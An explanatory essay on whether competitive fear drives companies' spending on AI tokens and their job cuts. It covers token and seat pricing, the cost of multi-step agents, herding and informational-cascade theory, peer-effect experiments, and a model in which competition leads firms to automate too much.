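# Competitive pressure and company decisions on AI: does fear of missing out drive layoffs and token purchases?

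## How companies buy AI and what "fear of missing out" means

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Companies use it for work such as programming, customer service and drafting documents, and most rent it from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Spending has risen fast. In a survey of 2,360 executives by the consulting firm BCG, companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. Many companies have named AI as a reason for cutting jobs. One explanation is that AI now does work that people used to do. Another is that executives fear falling behind rivals, so they buy AI and cut staff before they know whether either step is worthwhile.

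### Tokens, seats and meters

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Developers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Many models also write intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI bills this reasoning as output, so a one-line answer can cost far more than its length suggests. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse, is cheap. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest models on sale, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

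A company can pay for these tokens through a fixed subscription or metered billing. With a subscription, it pays a set fee for each employee, or "seat", and the employee can use the product up to some limit. Business software worked like this for two decades, and annual price negotiations made its cost easy to forecast, according to PYMNTS's *Businesses Adapt AI Budgets to Match Usage-Based Pricing*. With metered billing, the company pays for each token, much as it pays for electricity.

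In 2026, vendors moved large customers toward paying for usage. GitHub (2026), which sells the programming assistant Copilot, explained that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, while GitHub absorbed much of the difference. From June 1 it kept its business prices at $19 and $39 per user per month but turned each fee into a credit of equal value to spend on tokens. Anthropic's seat fee, by contrast, buys only access. Under the terms in *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, every token costs extra at standard rates, and the older flat-fee seats end at each customer's next renewal. Administrators can set spending limits for the organization or for one person, but Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* confirms that the plan has no ceiling if they set none. The analyst firm Forrester warned in *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts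 AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* that a small group of heavy users can then account for most of the bill.

The heaviest use comes from agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a test program and choosing each step in light of the last result. At every step the software sends the model the whole history of the task again. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps the agent has written or fetched only 100,000 tokens of new material, but the model has read

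2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens.

At Fable 5.2's full input price, that reading costs $20.40, compared with 1.6 cents for a single question of 2,000 tokens. Caching lowers the cost to about $1.29, excluding charges for output and for writing to the cache, but that is still about 80 times the price of the single question. Because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, a task twice as long costs more than twice as much.

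Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect on 500 real software-repair problems, with eight models and four runs per problem. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off, and in the expensive runs the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. When models had to predict their own token use, they underestimated it. The models in the study are now a generation or more old, so the exact ratios will have changed, but Anthropic's current guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, still describes the same re-sending of the full conversation.

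Tokens became much cheaper over the same period. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But a company's bill also depends on how many tokens each task uses and how many tasks it runs. If the price per token falls to a tenth and a task uses a thousand times as many tokens, the task costs a hundred times as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used data from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to eighteen, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A company that keeps running the same tasks on the same grade of model should therefore see its bill shrink, but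 few seem to have done that. An earlier edition of Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Manage costs effectively*, put the average cost at about $50 to $60 per developer per month in mid-2025. By August 2026, Anthropic put it at $150 to $250.

Such sums are small next to a programmer's salary, but they add up across a large company. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain & Company calculated in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) that $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $48 million a year, an expense no general manager had planned for.

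### Who decides, and when

Chief executives increasingly make decisions about AI themselves. In a BCG (2026) survey of 640 chief executives, 72% called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of the year before, and half believed that their own job depended on getting AI right. The figure was lower when BCG asked who actually sets AI strategy. In *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), which covered 351 chief executives and 274 board members, 47% of the chief executives named themselves, and most of the others named the executive team or the board. Heads of engineering rarely set the strategy, but they and their staff largely determine the bill because they choose the default model and how long its sessions last. Anthropic traces most unexpectedly high spending to those two choices.

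The finance chief has to fit all this into an annual budget. Companies whose financial year is the calendar year do that work in the autumn. Neely, for example, was discussing 2027 budgets in mid-October 2026 (*The 2027 AI budget is about inference, not licences*, 2026). A budget fixed in the autumn works better for seats, whose number is known, than for tokens. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by the end of April, according to Bergmann's *What is tokenmaxxing?* (2026). More than half of businesses face significantly higher AI costs than they expected, Cawley reported in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (2026). Most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had passed its approved limit, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026).

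Companies can also leave jobs unfilled to pay for AI, whether or not the AI does any of the work. Neely cites a plan by Michael Domanic of Section, a vendor, for a company of 1,000 people. It puts AI costs at $6.6 million a year, about 80% of it for usage and 7% for licenses. To help pay for this, the company would leave unfilled about 30 of the 120 posts that fall vacant each year, which would free $3.25 million. These figures are one vendor's estimates.

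### Three claims that come apart

Public argument about AI and layoffs often combines three claims: that fear of rivals drives executives' decisions, that AI causes the job cuts, and that the decisions benefit the company. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an insurer buys AI agents for its claims department and cuts 50 jobs in the same year. Here are three ways this could have happened.

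In one case, only the claim about fear is true. The chief executive bought the agents because two competitors had announced theirs, and nobody estimated a return. The agents settle few insurance claims and cost more than they save. The insurer cut the 50 jobs because it had lost a large contract, but it blamed AI in its press release, a practice known as AI washing.

In another, the finance chief approved the purchase after a careful trial, without considering competitors. The agents took over routine claims, so 50 clerks lost their jobs. Mistaken payouts then cost more than the wages saved, so the decision lost money even though fear of missing out played no part in it.

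Alternatively, fear played no part in the purchase. The trial went well, the clerks stayed, and faster settlements drew in new customers whose business more than covered the token bill. The purchase didn't eliminate the 50 jobs, which were in a branch that the insurer had decided to close before anyone mentioned AI.

A company may lay people off because it expects AI to do their work next year. AI is a cause of this anticipatory layoff in the ordinary sense that those people would have kept their jobs without it. But the company is acting on a forecast, so the layoff is not evidence that the software can do the work.

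### A test for fear of missing out

Competitive pressure can make it sensible for a company to follow its rivals in buying AI. Suppose a company expects AI to cost $5 million a year and save it $2 million. The savings alone don't justify the purchase. But if the company also sees a 40% chance that staying behind while rivals adopt AI will lose it customers worth $10 million a year in profit, the expected loss from staying behind is $4 million a year. Avoiding that loss brings the total benefit to $6 million, so the purchase is worth making. If the chance of losing the customers is only 20%, the total benefit is $4 million and the company should not buy.

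Fear of missing out (FOMO) is used here in the narrower sense of committing money or cutting staff mainly because rivals do or might, without estimating a return that would justify the decision on its own. That return includes avoided losses, as in the example. The definition concerns how the company decided, so a purchase made from FOMO can still earn a good return by luck, and a failed purchase wasn't necessarily made from FOMO.

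BCG uses the term more loosely. In its survey of boards, about 60% of chief executives said their board was rushing AI, and BCG attributes "board FOMO" to directors who know little about the technology. Its chart on this point covers directors who called themselves uncertain of their AI knowledge, who were 2% of the 274 directors, or about five people. Even in a larger sample, wanting to go faster would not prove fear of missing out, because a director may have a sound estimate of how much delay would hurt the company.

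Outsiders cannot see motives, but they can look for four signs:

- Nobody estimated a return before the company committed itself. An estimate written afterwards counts for little, since an executive can always name a loss from staying behind that is large enough to justify the purchase. A small trial is different: its purpose is to produce the estimate.
- The company rewards usage instead of results, as in "tokenmaxxing", the practice of treating high token use as good work. Managers may defend this as a way to get reluctant staff to experiment, which is plausible for a few months and less so once pay or promotion depends on it.
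- Cuts come before the system works. A company with strong trial results might reasonably stop hiring early. Dismissing experienced staff on the strength of a demonstration is harder to explain.
- Disappointing results change nothing. In BCG's survey 94% of chief executives said they would keep up or raise AI investment even if it did not pay off within a year. That fits FOMO, but it also fits any investment with a long payback. What distinguishes them is whether the company fixed in advance a date or a result at which it would stop.

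All four could also be true of a company that is badly run, or one whose chief executive is very enthusiastic about the technology. To count as FOMO, the decision must also depend on rivals. For example, it might follow their announcements, or the board papers might cite competitors instead of the expected return.

### From a faster task to a more productive company

Much of the evidence on whether these decisions benefit companies measures individual tasks, not whole companies. A task-level gain is the change in speed or quality when someone uses AI for a piece of work. Firm-level productivity is a whole company's output or revenue per worker, or per unit of all its inputs. Suppose developers are a tenth of a company's staff and spend 30% of their week writing code, and AI halves the time that takes. The task-level gain is large, but it frees only 15% of the developers' time, or 1.5% of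 the company's working hours.

How much the company gains from those hours depends on how it uses them. If the extra code waits for a reviewer, or adds features that no customer wanted, the company gains nothing and must still pay for the tokens. According to Bergmann, Uber's chief operating officer said the company could not connect its rising token use to better features for customers. A company can also gain more than the total time saved, for instance by reorganizing its work around the new tool and bringing a product to market months earlier.

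Both kinds of gain and all three claims require a comparison with what would have happened without AI. If a company cuts 8% of its staff after adopting AI, and similar companies that did not adopt it cut 6%, AI could explain only 2 of the 8 percentage points. The companies must be similar because a company in trouble may buy AI and dismiss people for the same underlying reason, and a thriving one may buy AI while it hires.

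Whether a company's decision to adopt AI paid off depends on how its profit compares with what it would have made had it stayed out while its rivals went ahead, not with last year's profit. A company with flat profits may have made a good decision if its profits would otherwise have fallen. This comparison gets harder as adoption spreads, because the companies that stay out become fewer and less typical. If they lose customers to the adopters, the adopters will look more productive even if the industry as a whole produces no more than before.

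## Theory: why executives follow their rivals

Companies in one industry often adopt a new technology within a few years of each other. Sometimes they are all responding to the same change, such as a fall in the technology's price. Economists and sociologists have also described several ways one company's decision can cause another's. Economists use the term "herding" for copying others either because their choices seem to reveal useful information or because it is safer to be wrong in company.

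### Failing together

Suppose a company's rivals are all buying the same kind of AI system, and its chief executive must decide whether to buy one too. The system will work for everyone or for no one. With probability 0.3 it works and the company gains $10 million. With probability 0.7 it fails and the company loses $6 million. In millions of dollars, the expected value is

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2,

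so the company should decline.

But the executive also has a job to protect. If the rivals succeed without the company, the board dismisses the executive with probability 0.5. If everyone fails together, that probability is only 0.05, because the directors can see that other companies made the same mistake. Otherwise the job is safe. The risk of dismissal is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% for adopting and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% for abstaining. An executive who cares only about keeping the job adopts, which costs the company $1.2 million on average. This executive would adopt whenever the system had more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of working, while the company needs a chance of at least 37.5% to break even.

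Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why employers might judge managers in this way. In their model, two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each has a private signal, good or bad, about whether it will pay off. An able manager's signal contains information and a less able manager's is noise, but neither knows which kind they are. The managers care only about their employers' opinion of them, which employers revise after seeing the decisions and the results.

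Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because part of any investment's return is unpredictable. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*, describe able managers as observing "a piece of the same truth". If B agrees with A, employers take that as a sign that both are able, but if B disagrees, at least one of them looks less able. So B may copy A despite a bad signal, and if the investment fails, they share the blame.

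Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on these shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers' signals are right 80% of the time, and other managers' signals are right half the time. Everyone initially gives the investment a 60% chance of paying off. A gets a good signal and invests. B then gets a bad signal, which cancels A's good one and leaves B's estimate at 60%.

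Employers who assumed that B's decision reflected B's own signal would raise their estimate that B is able from 50% to 62% if the decision turned out right, and lower it to 29% if it turned out wrong. Investing is more likely to turn out right, so their estimate would average 48% if B invested and 42% if B declined. B therefore invests. If success brings $10 million and failure costs $20 million, B's company loses $2 million on average. B would also have invested after a good signal, so nobody learns anything from the decision.

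If reputational herding applies to AI, late adopters would go ahead even when their own trials disappoint, and boards would forgive failures shared by the whole industry. The effect should be stronger among hired executives than among owners who run their own companies, because such owners cannot be dismissed. In surveys of their motives, chief executives do report fearing for their jobs over AI.

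### Learning from what rivals do

An executive with no career worries might still follow rivals because those rivals may know something the executive doesn't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can lead to an informational cascade, in which each person does best to copy earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests.

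In the simplest version, companies decide one after another whether to adopt. The technology is worth either 1 or 0 to all of them, with equal probability, and costs ½. Each company has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, which is above ½. It sees what earlier companies chose, but not their signals or their results. The decisions then go as follows:

- The first company follows its own signal.
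- The second can infer that signal. If its own agrees, it makes the same choice. If its own disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
- If the first two both adopted, the third adopts even with a bad signal, because their choices are stronger evidence than its own.
- The fourth company knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so it learns nothing from the third and is in the same position. So is every company after it.

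Cascades start quickly. The probability that none has begun after an even number *n* of companies is (*p* − *p*²)^(*n*/2), which for *p* = 0.7 is 0.04% after ten companies. They are also often wrong. The long-run probability of a cascade on the wrong choice is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)],

or about 25% for *p* = 0.7. If nine such companies pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 10% of the time. In a cascade the later companies' information is lost, because they don't act on it.

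Since so little information supports a cascade, a little more can end it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a public report can do this even if it is less reliable than one company's private signal, however many companies have already followed. With *p* = 0.75, the chance that the thousandth company is in a correct cascade is 81% without public reports, 86% if one report appears on average along the way, and 98% if ten do. They cite a possible real case in a New Mexico village, where 84 farmers were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share growing it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

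The order of decisions matters too. If the best-informed company goes first, every later company copies it, so the whole industry relies on one company's signal. A respected technology company that announced an AI program early could lead others to copy it in this way.

The basic herding model assumes a yes-or-no choice, but companies can also choose how much to spend on AI. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, acknowledged that herds disappear from this model when investors can choose how much to invest, because a doubtful follower would invest a little and others could infer its doubts from the amount. They argued that herding still occurs once investors can also choose when to invest. Herding on AI is more plausible still if rivals hear that a company has adopted AI but not how much it spends on tokens.

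If a cascade explains AI adoption, companies should change course soon after credible public measurements show poor returns. Adoption that continues through a long run of bad results must have some other cause.

### Bandwagons, fashion and legitimacy

Companies sometimes keep copying their rivals even after bad news about what they are copying. *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, 1993) modeled how the number of adopters can itself put pressure on companies that haven't adopted. Those companies may fear looking different from everyone else, which the paper calls institutional pressure. They may also fear below-average performance if many competitors profit from adopting, which is competitive pressure. In the simulations, any innovation with ambiguous returns could spread this way.

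Small differences between companies can decide how far a bandwagon goes. Imagine ten companies. The first adopts a technology unprompted, the second adopts it once one company has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have adopted it. If the second company instead waits for two adopters, adoption stops at the first company, even though the technology is just as good. Two similar industries could therefore end up with very different levels of AI use.

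*Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) extended the model to let potential adopters hear about others' results. Bandwagons still occurred when those results were unprofitable. The paper's examples of practices whose gains are hard to quantify include downsizing, so the theory covers job cuts as well as purchases.

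In a related explanation from 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations facing uncertainty copy others they see as legitimate or successful. Copying can win the approval of investors and business partners even if it doesn't improve the organization's work. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process* says this tradition generally assumes that social pressure shapes adoption more than strategic foresight does, and that the number and prestige of the first adopters influence who follows. A company that buys AI for legitimacy would choose visible steps, such as a public announcement or a new executive title, and might change little else.

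Peer influence may also fade once a practice is widely accepted. Rossman (2009), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, argued that people look to their peers when an innovation lacks legitimacy, but adopt it regardless of their peers once it is legitimate enough. If AI has reached that stage, a company may buy it because modern companies are supposed to have it, whatever its closest rivals are doing. Researchers looking for imitation between rivals would then find little, even if few companies had estimated the return on their purchases.

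Abrahamson's later work on management fashion added the role of the people who promote new practices, such as consultants, business schools and the business press. They present a technique as the latest step in rational management, and managers adopt it to look up to date. If this explanation is right, companies will lose interest when the promoters move on, whether or not the technique worked. Many consulting firms both publish surveys about AI and sell advice on it, so they have a direct stake in promoting it.

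### Racing to adopt first

In the example above, the company lost nothing by abstaining. Suppose instead that it loses $8 million if it abstains and its rivals succeed, because customers leave for companies with better or cheaper service. Abstaining is then worth −0.3 × 8 = −$2.4 million, while adopting is still worth −$1.2 million. Adopting is now right for the company as well as for the executive, as it would be for any such loss above $4 million. An outsider would see the executive buy the same system at the same time in both cases, but shareholders who knew the figures would approve only in the second.

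Each company in this industry expects to lose $1.2 million, so all of them would be better off if none bought the system. But they may buy it anyway, because the first to move can take customers from the rest. Fudenberg and Tirole studied this kind of race in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Suppose two companies can adopt a technology whose cost falls every year. The company that moves first would earn $10 million if it waited until 2030, and $1 million less for each year it moves earlier. The company that moves second earns $4 million. If each expects the other to move in 2030, each would rather move in 2029 and earn $9 million. But then the other would prefer 2028, and so on back to 2024, when moving first earns the same $4 million as moving second.

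Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality holds for two companies but not always for larger groups. They also found that if the gain from being first is small enough, both companies can wait and adopt together later. With AI, that gain could be small or large. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic gains little from being first, because its rivals can rent the same model the next day. It gains more if early use brings in customers who stay, or data that rivals cannot buy.

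Races and herding also differ in timing. In a race, one company adopts the technology before it is cheap or proven, and its rival may follow much later, while herding companies follow soon after the first. Competition can also push companies to cut too many jobs, as in the AI Layoff Trap model, where each company's layoffs reduce the others' sales.

### The value of waiting

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the best-known argument against hurrying in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The argument applies when an investment is hard to undo, its return is uncertain and the company can postpone it. By investing now, the company gives up the chance to learn more before deciding, and a simple estimate of expected profit leaves out the value of that chance.

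In the original example, suppose the company can watch its rivals for a year and buy the system only if it works for them. If delay costs nothing, waiting is worth 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, compared with −$1.2 million for buying now. Waiting can be better even when buying now looks profitable. If the chance of success were 0.5, buying now would be worth $2 million and waiting $5 million.

Delay usually does cost a company money when rivals can take its customers. Let *R* be what a late adopter ends up with if the system works. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × *R*, which beats buying now as long as *R* is above −$4 million. A company that never adopts ends up with −$8 million. So the threat of losing $8 million in customers justifies buying immediately only if a company that followed a year later would still lose more than $4 million. An executive's claim that "we can't afford to be left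 behind" is therefore a reason to adopt eventually, but whether to adopt now depends on how hard it would be to catch up.

Some parts of an AI program are easier to reverse than others. A company can usually stop buying tokens within weeks or at the end of a contract, and a small trial gives it information it could not get by watching others. Layoffs are harder to reverse because dismissed staff take their knowledge with them, and rehiring is slow and expensive. The theory therefore supports early trials and late job cuts, and it makes anticipatory layoffs the hardest step to defend.

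Waiting works only if the company can see how its rivals' systems performed. If it sees only that its rivals bought them, it may join a cascade a year later. And if every company waits, none of them learns anything.

### Telling self-protection from sound strategy

An executive protecting a career and one protecting market share may make the same purchase at the same time. Terlaak (2007) noted a similar ambiguity in bandwagons, where early adopters may make a practice more valuable to others or only reveal how valuable it already was. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where each predicts different behavior.

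| What to observe | If executives are protecting themselves | If the company would really lose business |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Hired executives with insecure jobs, more than owner-managers | Companies whose customers can easily switch, whoever runs them |
| What they adopt | Projects that directors and investors can see | Whatever affects price or quality, including unannounced changes |
| How they respond when rivals' projects fail | They continue while most rivals do | They cut back, because the threat has shrunk |

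Suppose the company in the example could lose customers worth $8 million and has no option to wait. Adopting is then right for the company if the chance of success is above 25%, but a self-protecting executive adopts if it is above 9%. Between those figures, only self-protection explains the purchase. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would therefore need to know what the executive believed about the odds at the time. Emails, board papers and trial results could show that, but companies rarely publish them.

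### Studies of peer effects in AI adoption

Adoption figures alone cannot show that companies influence each other, because rivals face the same prices and news. Three recent experiments address this problem by giving randomly chosen companies information about their peers.

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect on AI plans. The experiment covered 3,316 companies in twelve EU countries, through a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Each company estimated what share of similar companies had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy. Half the companies then saw the true figures. On average, companies had underestimated the share at home by 14 percentage points and the foreign share by 7. Those that saw the figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared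 with 8.3% in the control group.

The effect came from beliefs about domestic peers, while beliefs about foreign peers had no significant effect. When a company expected one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raised the planned AI share of its own investment by 0.57 points. The companies may have feared losing business to local rivals, or they may have learned more from companies in similar conditions. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets (0.80 against 0.42), which suggests competition, but the statistical basis for this comparison is weak. The experiment also measured only planned investment, which companies reported in the same survey that gave them the information. It is still good evidence that companies respond to each other. Most of these companies initially underestimated how many of their rivals were investing,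 which does not fit the usual account of AI hype.

An earlier experiment on about 3,000 Italian companies gave a different result for AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey to tell half the companies how many competitors had adopted advanced technologies. The information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on plans for AI, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. Cullen and colleagues suggest that many companies were already planning to use AI, and that others were cautious because their peers' use was still experimental. The effect on robot plans appeared larger in concentrated markets, the opposite of the European pattern for AI, but the difference was not significant. The two studies together therefore don't settle how much competition matters relative to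 learning.

In Menkhoff's *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (2025), German companies became more optimistic about what AI could do after receiving information about its documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. When the survey respondent had high decision authority, the company was more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This looks like learning, since adoption followed a change in beliefs about productivity. News of competitors' adoption also had direct effects. Companies already using AI cut their prices, as they would if they expected tougher competition. Companies not yet using it became more optimistic about their own business, which fear would not easily explain.

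Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Herding Toward AI*, used employees' online profiles to measure how closely companies followed their peers in building up AI skills. Following peers was associated with about $630,000 more in capital investment when the company could also absorb outside knowledge. However, the measure may include companies that responded to the same market in similar ways without copying each other.

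The same difficulty affects a study inside Microsoft that LeadDev reported in 2026. Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva tracked the use of a command-line coding agent among tens of thousands of engineers. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying the tool if more than a quarter of their wider peer group used it. For someone who would otherwise have a 20% chance, that means about 44%. Engineers in the same part of a company do similar work, so some of this difference may reflect how well the tool suited them all. Whether engineers kept using the tool depended on how well it fitted their work.

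The most direct evidence on appearances comes from a doctoral dissertation, Ju (2026), *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?* Ju ranked companies against their peers on the AI investment they disclosed and on their actual investment, estimated from data on employees with AI skills. Companies under stronger technological pressure from peers were more likely to rank higher on disclosure than on investment. The gap was wider where managers stood to gain from investors' good opinion or wanted to avoid looking behind, as theories of reputation and legitimacy would predict, and narrower where disclosure risked giving competitors useful information. Some of the AI investment that rivals announce, and that executives may feel they have to match, is therefore exaggerated.

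## Theory: when competition makes firms cut too many jobs

In the theories so far, a company reacts to what its rivals do or might do. Competition can produce too many layoffs even when every company ignores its rivals' choices, because workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less at many companies, most of which had no part in the layoff. Economists call this loss of sales at other companies a demand externality.

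Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) modeled this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap*, released in March and revised in June. They concluded that competing firms would automate more work than is good for their combined profits, even if every firm foresaw this. Their examples include the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026.

### The model

The model describes a sector with several identical firms, where each position in a firm covers one task. AI and people produce the same output per task, so automation changes a firm's costs but not its output. All firms sell at one price, which adjusts until customers buy everything, so each firm has an equal share of total sales. Workers spend part of their income on the sector's product, but in the basic version owners spend none of theirs on it.

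| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 |
| *α* | Share of its tasks a firm automates, and so the share of staff it lays off | the firm chooses |
| *w* | Wage per task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| *k* | Difficulty of integrating AI; automating a share *α* costs *kα*²/2 per position | 1 |
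| *λ* | Share of income that workers spend on the sector's product | 0.5 |
| *η* | Share of lost wages that new jobs, benefits or other income replace | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | Spending the sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |

The last row follows from the two above it. A laid-off worker who earned 1 recovers 0.3 and loses 0.7. The worker would have spent half of that 0.7 in the sector, so the sector loses 0.35.

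Compared with no automation at all, a firm's profit per position changes by

*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2,

where *ᾱ* is the average automation rate across all firms. The first term is the firm's own saving. The second is its share of the sector's lost sales, which depends on everyone's layoffs. The third is the cost of integration, which rises faster and faster because firms automate the easiest tasks first.

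When one firm automates a little more, the average rises by only 1/*N* as much. The firm's gain from a further bit of automation is therefore *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*. It stops when this reaches zero, at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms moved together, the average would rise one for one and each would feel the full loss *ℓ*. Their combined profit is highest at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. These formulas apply when both rates lie between 0 and 1; otherwise, firms automate nothing or everything.

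With the numbers in the table, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, while 35% would maximize joint profit. At 65%, a firm saves 0.244 per position after integration costs but loses 0.228 in sales, for a gain of about 0.016. At 35%, it would save 0.184 and lose 0.123, for a gain of 0.061. Workers' total income also falls further at 65%, to about 55% of its original level instead of 76%.

No firm can do better by automating less than 65%. If all seven agree on 35% and one goes to 65% instead, its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.106, and each of the others' gains falls to 0.046. If six firms automate 65% and one stays at 35%, that firm is 0.029 worse off than if nobody had automated. Rivals' choices affect how much a firm earns but not which rate is best for it, so 65% is what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

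The gap widens with competition because competition spreads the cost of each layoff over more companies. A monopolist would bear the entire loss of sales and choose 35%. Two firms would choose 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would choose almost 70%. This runs against economists' usual expectation that competition corrects waste.

### When automation is all or nothing

If integration costs nothing (*k* = 0), a firm automates either every task or none. The choice can then become a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by a course that leaves both worse off. Take two firms with more expensive AI (*c* = 0.6) whose workers spend 80% of their income in the sector and recover a quarter of lost wages. The saving per task is 0.4 and the lost demand is 0.6, of which each firm bears half. One firm's change in profit per position is then:

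| | The other firm keeps its staff | The other firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its staff | 0 | −0.3 |
| It automates | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Automating is better in both columns, but each firm loses 0.2 when both automate. Talking wouldn't prevent this loss, because a firm that believed its rival's promise to keep its staff would still earn more by automating.

The dilemma arises only if the lost demand exceeds the saving. In the seven-firm example, the saving is twice the lost demand, so full automation would also maximize joint profit if integration were free. The gap in that example disappears once *k* falls to 0.35, because both rates reach 100%. The June revision appears to develop this case. According to Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), the revision describes a "post-labor economy" in which AI has eliminated wages and firms no longer automate more than is socially best.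 A revised abstract, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, limits the main model to "a transitioning economy". So the trap applies while AI can do much of the work but people still do the rest more cheaply.

### Too many layoffs without fear

In this model, the AI works, its costs are known, and each firm correctly calculates the return on every task it automates. A firm would make the same decision if it knew nothing about its rivals, so FOMO plays no part. The layoffs are caused by AI itself, not by anticipation of what it might do. Widespread layoffs that hurt the companies making them are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of fear.

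The basic model also has no race for customers, because all firms keep equal market shares whatever they do. Suan Dusit University's summary says that firms which don't automate lose market share, but share matters only in an extension where AI produces more per task than a person. A firm can then take sales from its rivals by automating faster, but since they all do this, nobody's share changes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The effect raises the rate of automation firms choose without changing the rate that would be best for them jointly, so better AI widens the gap between the two. AI that is merely cheaper raises both rates equally.

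### How much demand do layoffs destroy?

The result depends heavily on *λ*, the share of income that workers spend in their own sector. The example uses 50%, but few people spend close to half their pay on their own industry's products. Programmers, for example, spend very little on business software. If *λ* is 2%, the lost demand per task falls to 0.014, and firms automate 69.8% of tasks, only 1.2 percentage points above the joint optimum of 68.6%.

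Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in each industry reduce spending in all the others. That is true, but treating the whole economy as one sector changes the model. *λ* is then close to 1 and the number of firms is very large, which makes the gap large. However, the money a firm saves can no longer leave the sector. It goes to the firm's owners, its AI supplier and the people who install the system, all of whom spend some of it.

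In February 2026 Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research responded that production generates income and that whoever receives that income is likely to spend it, according to Finviz.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for owners' spending in an extension. If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the gap in the seven-firm example shrinks from 30 percentage points to 26. The effect is small because the last tasks a firm automates save it very little after integration costs. Automating them therefore adds almost no profit for owners to spend, but workers lose as much in wages as on any other task.

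That answers the objection about profits but not the one about other payments. In the model, the money that firms spend on AI and on installing it still leaves the sector. In a whole economy, it is income for engineers, chipmakers and electricity companies. The loss of demand then depends on how much less these recipients and the owners spend than the laid-off workers would have. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the new recipients spend 60, moving a dollar from workers to them initially removes 30 cents of demand, not 90. The externality remains, but it is much smaller than it would be if only workers' spending counted.

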